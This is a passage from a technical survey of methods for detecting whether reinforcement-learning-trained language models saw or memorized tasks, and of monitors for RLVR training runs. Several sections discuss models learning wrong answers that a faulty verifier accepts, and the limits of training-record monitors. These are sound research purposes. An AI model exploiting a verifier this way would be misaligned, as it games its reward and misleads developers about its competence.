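The likelihood tests fail because of what RLVR rewards, but they can work with a different reward. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a detector that trains the suspect model further with GRPO and rewards it for reproducing the candidate text. Dai and colleagues applied a version of this method to a model that had learned some competition problems through supervised training. Their version shifted the output stage's predictions in favor of the seen problems by about 0.18.

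### How RLVR narrows a model's answers

Making a rewarded token more likely makes its alternatives less likely, which usually lowers token entropy. Researchers call this entropy collapse when it happens throughout a model's answers. The fall in pass@256 during long runs is also a sign that the model's answers are becoming less varied.

Entropy collapse also affects tasks outside the training set. Many tasks share phrases and methods, and the same weights produce the answers to all of them, so a pattern that training reinforces on one problem will also appear on others.

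Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured how much of the narrowing is specific to seen tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps (about six epochs), sampled 32 rollouts per task at several checkpoints, and collected the three-word fragments that appeared in at least half of a task's rollouts. GPT-4o sorted these into restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", and reasoning steps such as equations. The reasoning fragments increased fastest.

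| Training step | Repeated reasoning fragments, seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 | 16 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 | 556 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 | 1,178 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 | 1,197 |

From step 50 to step 200, the count rose by 3,817 on seen tasks and by 2,636 on unseen ones, so about two-thirds of the increase on seen tasks did not come from training on those particular tasks. In the last 50 steps, the two counts rose by almost the same amount. Longer answers contain more fragments, which may explain part of the growth, but wording on seen tasks also became less varied according to a measure that corrects for length.

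Zhang and colleagues grouped the rollouts by shared reasoning fragments and found two to four groups for most seen tasks. About 45% of the seen tasks had at most two groups, compared with 22% of the unseen ones. These figures come from only about 50 tasks of each kind.

### Min-kNN Distance

Zhang and colleagues turned this difference into a detector called Min-kNN Distance. It samples 32 rollouts for a task and compares every pair by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other:

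D_ij = edits between rollouts i and j / length of the longer one

NN_i = the smallest D_ij for any other rollout j

score = the average of the k smallest values of NN_i

The strings "x = 7" and "x = 17" differ by one inserted character, and the longer string has six characters, so their distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. NN_i is the distance from rollout i to its nearest neighbor, the most similar other rollout. A low score suggests that the model trained on the task.

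With four rollouts, the distances might be as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | – |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If k is 2, the score is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. If k is 3, it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.23. The average over all six pairs is 0.52, which would hide that A and B are nearly the same text.

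Nearest-neighbor distances are more useful than the average pairwise distance when the rollouts form several groups of similar solutions. If 32 rollouts fall into four equal groups, only 112 of the 496 pairs are within a group, so the average pair differs considerably. But every rollout has a close match, so the Min-kNN score is low. Zhang and colleagues used k = 10, so ten rollouts with close matches are enough for a low score, however much the other 22 vary.

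They tested the detector on four published models and four they trained themselves. For the published models, the seen tasks came from each model's training data and the unseen ones mostly from competitions. For their own models, both kinds came from the same source, either knights-and-knaves puzzles or SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The table compares the AUC of Min-kNN Distance with that of perplexity, calculated on the model's own answers.

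| Model | Same source? | Min-kNN Distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | No | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | No | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | No | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SimpleRL-32B | No | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, knights and knaves | Yes | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knights and knaves | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | Yes | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | Yes | 0.57 | 0.54 |
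| Mean | | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A mean AUC of 0.70 is well above chance but too low to establish that any single task was seen in training. If the scores of seen and unseen tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of unseen tasks will flag about 30% of seen ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, of which 50 were in the pool, it would flag about 15 seen tasks and 95 unseen ones. Averages over large groups of tasks are much more reliable if the groups are otherwise alike.

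The detector needs only the model's answers, not token probabilities or an earlier checkpoint. More rollouts and more randomness in sampling made it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens to save time, so for models that reason at length, they compared only the openings of solutions.

### Self-Critique

Low token entropy alone is an unreliable sign of exposure, so Tao and colleagues designed Self-Critique, a detector that tests whether the model can depart from its usual solution when asked.

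The model first answers the task by always choosing its most probable token, and the detector records the entropy at every token. The model then receives the task again together with this answer and a request for "a different reasoning path" or an alternative solution. The detector records the entropies of the new answer too and compares the two sequences, E₁ and E₂:

score = cosine(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

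The detector pads the shorter sequence with zeros. The cosine is 1 if the two sequences have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. A high score means the model stayed close to its first answer, which Tao and colleagues treat as a sign that it trained on the task.

Suppose the first answer has token entropies of 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the second has 0, 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0. Both vectors have norm 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The first answer has four tokens and the second has five, so the score is 0.96 × 4/5 ≈ 0.77.

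Comparing the sequences position by position is a potential weakness. If the model repeated its first answer with one predictable word added in front, the sequence would change from 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6 to 0, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the cosine would fall to zero. The effect would be milder in real answers, which have fewer exact zeros, but a small shift could still hide a repeated solution.

The second prompt has to include the first answer for detection to work. When Tao and colleagues left that answer out and only asked for an unconventional approach, detection fell almost to chance. Rewording the request made little difference.

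The RL-MIA benchmark (MIA stands for "membership inference attack") was built to test the detector. It adds known tasks to a reinforcement-learning pool and holds out similar ones.

| Source | Rest of the pool | Seen tasks added | Times each appears | Unseen tasks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | About 46,000 mathematics problems | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| AIME 2025 | About 46,000 mathematics problems | 15 | 2 | 15 |
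| Knights and knaves | 950 puzzles | 50 | 3 | 50 |
| SAT | 450 puzzles | 50 | 3 | 50 |

Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for perplexity. Detecting any difference is notable because two or three appearances are few compared with the 20 or more epochs in other studies.

However, the test sets are small, so the AUC estimates are imprecise. On the SAT puzzles, the 95% confidence intervals for Self-Critique's AUC were 0.56 to 0.76 for the Qwen model and 0.55 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-Math. For an AUC of 0.72 on 15 seen and 15 unseen AIME problems, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.90.

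Recall from pretraining can also obscure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test questions into the reinforcement learning training pool of a small Qwen model, and Self-Critique reached an AUC of 0.59. Its AUC was 0.88 on the tenth of the questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth.

### Why other groups got different results

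Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUC of just 0.51 for Self-Critique across their eight models. Four of those models use the same setup and starting models as RL-MIA, so their results can be compared directly with RL-MIA's.

| Model and tasks | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, knights and knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, knights and knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 |
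| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 |

With 50 seen and 50 unseen tasks, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.055, so two independent measurements should typically differ by less than 0.1. A difference of 0.09 or 0.13 could easily be chance, but all four differences go in the same direction and average 0.16, so something about the models or the procedure probably differed as well.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is one possible explanation. If Zhang and colleagues applied it to Self-Critique too, it would have cut off long answers. Two answers that both hit the limit would also have the same length, making their length ratio uninformative. Random sampling is another possible explanation, because Tao and colleagues found that Self-Critique works best when both answers use only the most probable tokens. Zhang and colleagues followed the original procedure for the other detectors but sampled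 randomly by default. They also trained new models, and separate reinforcement-learning runs can narrow a model's answers to different degrees.

A third group's results suggest that Self-Critique works better on some models than on others. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) further trained two published models, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and LIMR, both derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested Self-Critique on knights-and-knaves and SAT puzzles after one and two epochs. Its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.66 for Eurus but between 0.46 and 0.53 for LIMR. In other tests by Zhang and colleagues, on another published model, the AUC was 0.75 on the model's mathematics tasks but 0.47 on its programming tasks. An AUC measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well Self-Critique will work on another.

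Gwak and colleagues propose a detector that requires access to the model's internal signals. It replaces key information in a question with a blank and measures how much the signals change in each layer, compared with the changes for similar questions. It also measures how much the signals vary when the incomplete question is reworded. On the same puzzles, the detector's AUC was 0.78–0.82 for LIMR and 0.62–0.72 for Eurus. On a third model, Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math, its AUC was only 0.54 in a test with 30 seen and 30 unseen problems.

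### Comparing a model with its starting checkpoint

If the checkpoint from before RLVR is available, a detector can measure what changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, call their version Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing, or DIBA. It samples eight rollouts per task from each model and calculates both success rates. It also measures how much more probable the trained model's rollouts have become:

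shift = average of [ln P_trained(rollout) − ln P_start(rollout)]

A classifier combines these and related measurements into one score. The auditor must first train it on tasks already known to be seen or unseen.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on part of MATH's test set and used other problems from the same set as unseen tasks. They trained with GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that skips groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong. The table shows DIBA's AUC overall and by how often the models solved each problem.

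| Problems | 3B, GRPO | 3B, DAPO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Always solved, before and after | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| All others | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

DIBA can't detect whether a problem that the model always solved was in the training pool. The model learns nothing from such a problem under GRPO, so the problem can appear in every epoch and leave almost no trace. Problems that the model always solved made up more than a third of the problems for the 7B models.

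The trained model's success rate was the most informative single measurement for ranking tasks, so DIBA partly compares training and validation accuracy, one task at a time. Its AUC was near chance early in the run and rose as the gap between the two accuracies grew. It also misclassified some unseen problems as seen, typically easy ones on which the model did very well after training. When training improves unseen tasks as much as seen ones, DIBA has little to detect, so poor detection can be a sign of good generalization.

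These results come from favorable conditions, since the classifier was trained on labeled tasks of the same kind and the training runs lasted up to 60 epochs. A classifier trained on GRPO models did worse on DAPO models, and vice versa. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that further reinforcement learning can weaken the signals that contamination detectors depend on.

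### Were the seen tasks simply easier?

A model tends to answer an easy task much the same way each time, even if it has never trained on that task. A detector based on diversity can therefore look successful just because the tasks seen in training were easier.

This is a serious concern for the four published models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The 300 unseen tasks included 60 AIME problems, 100 from the harder BeyondAIME and 100 from Omni-Math, a collection of olympiad problems. The perplexity results also suggest that the seen and unseen tasks differed. Perplexity averaged an AUC of 0.67 on these four models but 0.53 on the four whose seen and unseen tasks came from the same source.

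Gwak and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their own main test, which used 30 problems from each model's training data ("seen") and 30 from AIME 2026 ("unseen"). They gave the Eurus problems to the model Eurus started from, before its reinforcement learning. That model solved 26.7% of the "seen" problems in at least one of five attempts, but only 3.3% of the unseen ones. The two sets therefore already differed in difficulty, or in familiarity from pretraining, before the training that the detector was supposed to reveal.

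Difficulty can't fully explain the detection results, because Min-kNN Distance had AUCs of 0.80, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.57 when both sets came from the same puzzle source, and all but the last are clearly above chance. DIBA also worked when all the problems came from a single collection. For published models, running the same detector on the starting checkpoint would show how much of the AUC comes from the choice of tasks.

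### Exposure and memorization

Exposure means that a task was in the training data, while memorization means that the model depends on something it stored about that particular task. Even a perfect exposure detector would not show whether the model memorized the task.

A model can train on a task without memorizing it. It may have solved the task reliably from the start, or training may have taught it a method that works equally well on new tasks. The model in Logic-RL apparently learned the general procedure for knights-and-knaves puzzles. Such a model may write very similar solutions every time, and low diversity would then be a sign of a settled method rather than memorization.

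A model can also memorize an answer without writing the same text each time. Min-kNN Distance compares whole rollouts, so it would miss a model that reaches a memorized answer through varied, partly meaningless derivations. Checking how often the final answers agree would reveal this pattern, though a model that understands the task would also give the same answer every time.

Low diversity also doesn't show which stage of training included a problem. Zhang and colleagues applied their detector to OpenR1-Distill-7B, which was trained to imitate a reasoning model's solutions. The detector distinguished the problems used in that training from other problems with an AUC of 0.76, higher than its average on the RLVR-trained models.

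The detector also works on paraphrased tasks. When GPT-4o reworded 300 training tasks of DAPO-Qwen-32B, the AUC of Min-kNN Distance fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The narrowing of rollouts therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording, and a developer can't hide a benchmark problem from this detector just by rewording it. But if the detector flags reworded copies, it may also flag unseen problems that closely resemble training problems, so a flag doesn't prove that the model trained on that exact task.

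A result that holds under paraphrase is weak evidence about memorization, because a stored solution and a general method both still work on a reworded problem. An easy task also stays easy when reworded, so low difficulty could still explain the result.

Measuring diversity on renumbered tasks would be more informative, because similar rollouts would suggest a settled method if they were correct and memorization if they kept ending in the original answer.

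## Using variants and diversity as monitors during training

A developer knows the task pool, can save a checkpoint at any step, and can test the model before the first update. Outsiders rarely have any of this access. A developer can therefore track the perturbation gap during a run and adjust training before the run ends.

### Building the monitor

The design below combines tests that researchers have so far mostly used separately.

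1. Before training, draw about 200 tasks at random from the pool. The run trains on them as usual, and the sample stays the same throughout. Choosing tasks that the model currently solves would bias the gap, because some of those successes are luck.
2. Write a variant of each task with a different correct answer, and check the answer with a program or a second person. Keep the size of the numbers and the number of steps about the same.
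3. Set aside about 200 fresh tasks from the same source that the run never trains on.
4. Test the starting checkpoint on all three sets, with several attempts per task and a prompt that suits the model.
5. Repeat the test at regular intervals with the same settings, and follow how far the gap has moved from its starting value.
6. Grade some of the accepted answers again with a check that the training run doesn't use.

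Researchers have tried several of these parts, but the full combination is still a proposal. Logic-RL plotted results on altered training puzzles over the course of a run, Chen et al. and Zeng et al. compared training results with validation results, and Helff et al. tracked the results of a second check on the same answers. None of these teams used a variant gap to decide when to change a run.

The starting measurement matters because a gap can exist for reasons unrelated to the pool, for example because Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems are hard to read. Fresh tasks are needed because scores on training tasks are biased. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimated an agent's true average reward during training in two ways. Estimates from separate validation episodes followed the true value closely, including its temporary drops, but estimates from the training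 data overfit, probably because the same data had also been used to update the agent.

With eight attempts per task, each measurement takes 600 × 8 = 4,800 rollouts. Chen and colleagues' run generated 8,192 rollouts per step, so measuring once per epoch would have added about 8% more rollouts. Baroian and Berger used 512 rollouts per step. In a run of that size, one measurement takes as many rollouts as about nine training steps, and measuring every 50 steps would add 19%.

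### A worked example

Suppose the monitor gives these accuracies, in percent.

| | Starting checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool tasks | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Variants | 38 | 62 | +24 |
| Fresh tasks | 39 | 61 | +22 |
| Gap between originals and variants | 2 | 18 | +16 |
| Gap between originals and fresh tasks | 1 | 19 | +18 |

The model has improved by 22 points on tasks it never trained on, so a little over half of its 40-point gain on the pool is general. The other 18 points are overfitting to the pool. Only 2 of those remain when the numbers in the tasks are changed, which suggests that most of the overfitting consists of stored answers. A score of 78% on the variants, instead of 62%, would have meant that the model had learned a working method for each pool task, and the remedy might be different.

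To find the error, calculate for each task how much its own gap changed:

dᵢ = (original − variant at the later checkpoint) − (original − variant at the start)

where each term is a success rate over several attempts. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.35 across 200 tasks, then

SE = 0.35 / √200 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% range for the 16-point change is about 11 to 21 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If 0.35 were instead the standard deviation of the gap at each checkpoint, and the errors at the two checkpoints were independent, the standard error of the change would be 3.5 points.

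A standard deviation of 0.35 is realistic only with repeated attempts at each task. If every task had the average success rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.33 with eight attempts per task and 0.93 with one. With one attempt per task, the standard error would be 6.6 points, and the monitor would miss most moderate changes. Even at a standard deviation of 0.35, a 2-point change reaches significance only with about 1,200 tasks.

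A monitor also tests the same run many times. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Successive measurements share a starting point and many of the same tasks, so the true false-alarm rate is lower, but still well above 5%. A stricter threshold helps, such as three standard errors (about 7.4 points) at two checkpoints in a row.

Before concluding that the pool is at fault, the developer should check how many wrong answers to the variants match the original tasks' answers, and calculate the gap separately for tasks that the starting model could complete from a partial prompt.

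### Cost, timing and false alarms

Other signals take fewer resources to track than variants but are harder to interpret. Each timing below comes from a single study, and the studies used different models and batch sizes, so the timings are only a rough guide.

| Signal | Extra cost | When it appeared | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool accuracy minus fresh-task accuracy | Rollouts on fresh tasks | After about 5 of 20 epochs (Chen and colleagues) | Fresh tasks of a different kind or difficulty |
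| Original accuracy minus variant accuracy | Writing and checking variants, plus rollouts | Little sign in about six passes (Logic-RL) | Variants that are harder |
| Second check on the same answers | Building the check | About step 250 of 500 (Helff and colleagues) | Mistakes in the second check |
| Similarity of rollouts | About 32 rollouts per task | Between steps 50 and 100 of 200 (Zhang and colleagues) | Easy tasks and settled methods |
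| Token entropy | Almost none | Often early in the run | Narrowing on all tasks, including new ones |

Signals that take little compute are useful for deciding when to run tests that take more. For example, a sudden fall in entropy is a reason to run the variant test earlier than planned. Detectors such as Min-kNN Distance and Self-Critique are less useful to a developer, who already knows which tasks are in the pool.

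### Why low entropy should not stop a run

A model can become less varied because it is improving. When it settles on a reliable method, its entropy falls on new tasks as well as old ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5% while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. Stopping the run at the first loss of diversity would have sacrificed much of the gain in pass@1.

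*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) suggests that remembering more solutions may keep a model's answers varied, with higher entropy as a by-product. The paper compared ordinary GRPO with ReMind, a method that reviews problems the model has already solved. Under GRPO, entropy fell between steps 50 and 150 while the model forgot more of its earlier solutions. Under ReMind, entropy recovered from an initial drop and stayed around 0.7 to 0.8. Models trained with each method solved about 500 problems at some point in the run, but at the end the GRPO model was failing about 190 previously solved problems and the ReMind model about 155. If higher entropy is a by-product of remembering, forcing it up directly might not prevent forgetting.

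Diversity doesn't always fall from the start of training. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested a base model and eleven RLVR checkpoints on 150 problems with 320 samples each. It measured the share of workable types of opening move that appeared among the correct answers.

| Training step | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workable openings found | 0.178 | 0.354 | 0.538 | 0.448 | 0.362 | 0.300 | 0.253 |

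Diversity fell by more than half between step 50 and the end of training, but a developer who compared only the start and end of training would conclude that the model had become more varied. The early rise may reflect improving accuracy, because a model with few correct answers can't have many different correct openings.

The later decline meant that, at step 275, the model no longer solved 33 of the 91 problems it had solved at step 50. It solved none of those 33 in up to 2,048 further attempts per problem, whereas 64 attempts were enough to solve each of 33 comparison problems. This is much stronger evidence of forgetting than a few missing successes in a small sample would be, but it isn't evidence of memorization.

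### Keeping the variants out of training

If a developer responds to an alarm by adding the variants to the training pool, the model may memorize their answers too. In the worked example, it could memorize twice as many answers, which would raise its accuracy on variants from 62% to 80% and close the gap, while its accuracy on fresh tasks stayed at 61%. The monitor would then no longer detect the memorization.

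Variants are more useful in training when they use new numbers each time a task appears, because no single answer stays correct. But the model can still learn a fixed procedure for each template, which changing the numbers won't reveal, so the developer should keep some templates out of training to test for this.

A set of variants also becomes less reliable as a test, though more slowly, if the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints or training settings. After dozens of choices, the best score is partly luck. The developer can avoid this by holding back a final set that nobody looks at until the run is over.

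### What the training record cannot show

In a September 2026 proof, Moya and colleagues showed that a monitor that sees only the training record cannot always tell correct answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The record in their proof includes every prompt, rollout and verdict, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about which answers are correct.

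The proof assumes that the verifier gives only a pass or a fail, accepts every correct answer, and doesn't change during the run. It compares a run in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. If both runs have the same tasks, starting model, training procedure and random choices, they produce the same first rollout, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so every later step is also identical. A monitor given identical records must reach the same result for both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first run or misses the errors in the second.

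Moya and colleagues derive two further limits. Even a monitor that detects that some accepted answers are wrong isn't guaranteed to identify which ones. No adjustment to training based only on the record is guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without also risking the correct ones. Both limits still hold if the verifier may reject some correct answers, because the indistinguishable cases remain possible.

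Knowing what the task requires can still rule out one of the two cases. Without that knowledge, the limit applies to entropy, reward curves, rollout similarity, and variants graded by the same verifier, so the monitor needs its sixth step.

The same paper gives a reason to take that step before training begins. In its simplest example, the model can give one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. The balance between the two accepted answers changes at the rate

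d/dt ln(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

where p_G is the probability of the correct answer, p_H that of the accepted wrong answer, and p their sum. Whichever is more common at the start gains on the other. In a larger simulation, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and it fell throughout when half were. Real models needn't follow the same thresholds, but a few hundred hand-checked answers from the starting checkpoint would show roughly where a run begins.

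### Predicting fragile answers without variants

Writing variants takes a lot of work, so an easier way to predict whether a model would still answer correctly after a problem changes would be useful. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition linked to the AI Mathematical Olympiad, tested whether anyone could do this and accepted entries until October 25, 2026. Each entry had to make this prediction when given a problem and a model that solves it.

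*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them unpublished. Mathematicians wrote templates for generating variants of the problems, along with programs that calculate the new answers. One template varies the side lengths of a triangle but requires one side to be more than twice as long as another, so that the geometry still works. Two simple baselines predicted robustness with 58% and 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The more accurate one used the model's confidence while it reasoned.

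Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe an entry based on difficulty in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* They measured how long one model reasoned about 497 olympiad problems. For each model in the small-model track, they trained a linear predictor of that length from the model's internal signals as it read the problem. Their entry predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. It needs no variants or rollouts at prediction time.

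On 34 labeled cases from the organizers, the predictor was right 28 times, compared with 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for a fixed guess per model. Its AUC was 0.88, which is somewhat inflated because Ishraq and colleagues chose the direction of the prediction after looking at the same 34 cases. The predictor did worse than chance on 137 cases from MATH, with an AUC of 0.35 (95% range 0.25 to 0.45), because the harder problems in that set were the more robust ones.

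Ishraq and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to differences in the kinds of change that caused answers to be labeled fragile. An answer counted as fragile if any one kind of change lowered accuracy by at least 25 points. On MATH, the decisive change was usually a rewrite that moved the problem to another subject area, and 88% of the easiest problems had received such a rewrite, compared with 45% of the hardest. On the organizers' problems, the most common decisive change was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say that no solution exists. The original pattern returned among the 39 MATH problems that had no subject-area rewrite, but the researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

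A more basic drawback for a training monitor is that the fragility labels in this data depended much more on the problem than on the model. In all 20 pairs where two of the small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. A predictor that uses only a problem's difficulty would give almost the same result at every checkpoint, even if the model memorized half the pool between checkpoints.

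The entry also shows how easily a developer could pick a poor monitor. The best of twelve versions of one familiarity measure reached an AUC of 0.87 on the available data, but classified only 4 of 14 hidden cases correctly. A simpler measure that had failed the team's own test classified 10 correctly. Neither result is precise, because each case changes accuracy by about 7 percentage points. But a monitor chosen because it worked best on one small dataset needs testing on another before a developer uses it to stop an expensive run.

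### Repairing the verifier or auditing its decisions

If a second check finds that many accepted answers are wrong, the verifier needs repair, because stopping training early only limits the damage. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* measured the effect of individual repairs on deliberately faulty verifiers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers accepted after each repair was added.

| Verifier | Original | After one repair | After further repairs |
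|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83 | 23, after requiring a marked final answer | 0, after stricter number matching |
| Tool calls | 87 | 75, after checking the tool's name | 37, after checking argument values; 0, after three more checks |
| Programs | 55 | 26, after ignoring printed text | 0, after adding hidden tests |

The zeros apply only to the wrong answers the author generated, and the starting rates are high by design. A more realistic test used an existing open-source mathematics checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. A stricter checker accepted none of them and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, down from 90. In other settings, this strictness could reject correct answers in unusual formats and teach a model formatting instead of mathematics.

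When nobody can write a complete verifier, people can audit some of the answers. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

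The correction makes audited wrong answers less likely, but first removes any part of that adjustment that would slow the growth in accepted answers. Probability therefore tends to move from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. The model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The task is artificial and has a single obvious trick, which makes a partial audit unusually informative. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would probably help less on tasks where each wrong answer is wrong in a different way.

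### Stopping early or changing the pool

There is little reason to continue training when the gap grows and accuracy on fresh tasks has stopped rising. If that accuracy is still rising, as it may be in the worked example, stopping would lose real improvement. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off with the training rule that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. Each cell in the table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent.

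| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Stopped after 10 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| Stopped after 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| 20 epochs, skipping problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
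| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 lowered pass@1 by 2 to 3 points but recovered 1.5 to 3.7 points of pass@256. The better choice depends on how people will use the model. Someone who gets one answer per question would prefer the longer run.

Refreshing the pool keeps the run going on new tasks. The best direct evidence that this helps is Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating each problem 100 times caused clear overfitting, while repeating it 25 times did not. Baroian and Berger's results also support this, but less strongly. Their method, Prompt Replay, filled up to three-quarters of each batch with medium-difficulty problems, each reused up to 15 times. Accuracy rose faster at first than in ordinary training but levelled off earlier. In two of their three comparisons, the ordinary run continued for longer and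 levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect overfitting to the reused problems, but they ran each setting only once and didn't test variants.

Repeating tasks is not a reliable warning sign on its own. When Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 problems at every step, it performed as well as or better than it did when trained on the full set of 13,000. They attribute this to the same peculiarity of Qwen2.5 models that lets them improve with random rewards. Replacing all the old tasks may also cause forgetting, since ReMind's results suggest that models forget less when they review earlier problems.

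### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Instead of stopping the whole run, Chen and colleagues' Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) stops training on individual problems that the model already solves fairly often. It gives each problem a weight based on m, the number of correct answers in n attempts:

u(m) = k × ∏ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

Each problem's weight is the expected slope from their argument about pass@256, now with k = 16 and still with n = 8. The weight is 6.0 for a problem with no correct answers, 2.1 with one, 0.66 with two and 0.19 with three. BBG sets weights below 0.09 to zero, so a problem with four or more correct answers has no effect on the model.

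As the table shows, BBG kept pass@256 at or slightly above its starting value on all three tests. On AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems. Ordinary GRPO still had the higher pass@1, by 1.9 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. BBG also has to generate attempts for the problems it then ignores.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure memorization. BBG should reduce memorization that comes from repeating solved problems many times, but it also gives considerable weight to problems solved only once in eight attempts. Those are the lucky or unsound successes through which models were most likely to memorize false statements in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment. Testing BBG-trained models on variants would show which effect is larger.

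### Dynamic Gradient Gating

*When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of repetition, updating the model several times on the same batch of rollouts. Developers would like to do this because generating rollouts often takes more than 80% of the computing time. Accuracy rises quickly at first but often collapses. As the model moves away from the version that generated the rollouts, a few words that were once very unlikely can dominate the updates.

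Miao and colleagues found that the collapse coincides with a sudden change in the model's last layer, which turns internal signals into word probabilities. The layers they tracked in the middle of the model stayed stable. Dynamic Gradient Gating therefore monitors g, the squared size of the gradient in the last layer, and calculates how unusual its latest increase is:

z = (increase in g − average recent increase) / standard deviation of recent increases

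If z exceeds a threshold, the method discards the update and generates a new batch. In the tests, it allowed up to four updates per batch. Across two Qwen models and four kinds of task, it matched the final performance of ordinary training with 2.0 to 2.9 times fewer rollouts and in 1.3 to 2.1 times less time. The size of the gradient across the whole model did not clearly predict the collapse.

The recommended thresholds are between 0.1 and 1.0. If the increases followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 would trigger on 31% of ordinary updates. That is acceptable here because a false alarm only means discarding one update and drawing a new batch, but the rate would be far too high for a rule that ends a run. The method also doesn't measure whether the tasks are new. A model can memorize its task pool gradually over many epochs of fresh rollouts, without causing the sudden jump in the gradient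 that the method detects.
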